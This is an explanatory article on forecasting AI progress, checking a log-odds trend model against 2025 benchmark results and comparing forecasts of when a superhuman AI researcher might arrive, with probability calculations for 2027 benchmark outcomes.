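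On revenue, the 80% intervals contained the result only 58% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way and a 58% interval extends 0.80, so these respondents would have needed intervals about 1.6 times as wide to reach 80%. Widening alone is a crude remedy, because the typical forecast was also much too low and the intervals should have been centred higher.

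A trend projection doesn't come with an uncertainty interval, so the forecaster has to build one from past errors. The forecasts for current benchmarks use a common rate, a gain of 0.14 in log-odds a month. The table shows how well that rate predicts results on the survey's four percentage-scored benchmarks for 2025.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Survey median | Common rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
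| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 93% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 74% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 64% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 63% | 40.7% |

The formula with the common rate missed by an average of 13 points, and the survey missed by 10. The formula had the larger error even though its rate comes partly from 2025 data that nobody had at the start of that year. It was too low on two benchmarks and too high on two, so there is no obvious correction to apply to every forecast.

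The formula's typical error (root mean square) was 0.80 in log-odds. Because that estimate rests on only four errors, an 80% interval should extend about 1.53 times that far in each direction, or 1.23. At the common rate, the FrontierCode 2.0 score would reach 87% by the end of 2027, which is 1.90 in log-odds. The interval runs from 0.67 to 3.13, or scores between 66% and 96%. The chance of reaching 80% is about 72%, even though the central projection is well above 80%.

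Even this may be too confident. All four errors come from the same year, so they give little indication of how large the errors would be in a year when the whole field speeds up or stalls. The forecast for the end of 2027 is also made almost 14 months ahead instead of 12.

### What forecasters expect in 2027

In an AI Futures Project forecast dated 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028.

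They reached the first date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
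| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates should carry less weight because most of the methods rely on evidence from one company. The full model also gives a later date if its runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May. METR's estimate of the total speed-up could be as low as 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, the AI-driven part would be only about 1.2 times, and the August model's forecast would not have been far off.

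The group's dates have moved a lot, getting later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update changed little, and in it Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027. It is sensible to change a forecast when strong evidence arrives, but a date that moved three years in three months could move back.

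If progress again runs at 65% of the pace the group predicted, the eight months from the November 2026 update to July 2027 would become a little over twelve, moving a July 2027 forecast to mid-November 2027. A December 2027 forecast would move to the summer of 2028. This correction is rough and could be wrong, since the group's most recent error was in the other direction.

Others are more cautious. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The UK AI Security Institute warned in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November that AI-assisted research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the institute admits in the letter that it doesn't know when this might happen or by how much, and says shortages of computing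 power and data could slow progress.

Marcus made the firmest sceptical forecast a year ago, writing in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that artificial general intelligence would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He said Kokotajlo had come to agree that it probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but Kokotajlo has since abandoned that view. Marcus's forecast is still open, and he gave no probability. If it is treated as a certainty, it will score either 0, the best possible score, or 1, the worst.

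None of these forecasts directly predicts which benchmarks agents will pass. Inc. Russia reports that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, so predicting benchmark results requires estimating the chance that a large speed-up reaches public models in time.

Suppose a forecaster gives the speed-up a 25% chance. If agents have a 30% chance of passing a benchmark at the normal pace and a 70% chance with the speed-up, their overall chance is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70%, or 40%. For a benchmark with chances of 90% and 98%, the same calculation gives 92%. The argument over 2027 therefore matters little for tasks that agents are already close to solving, but a good deal for harder ones.
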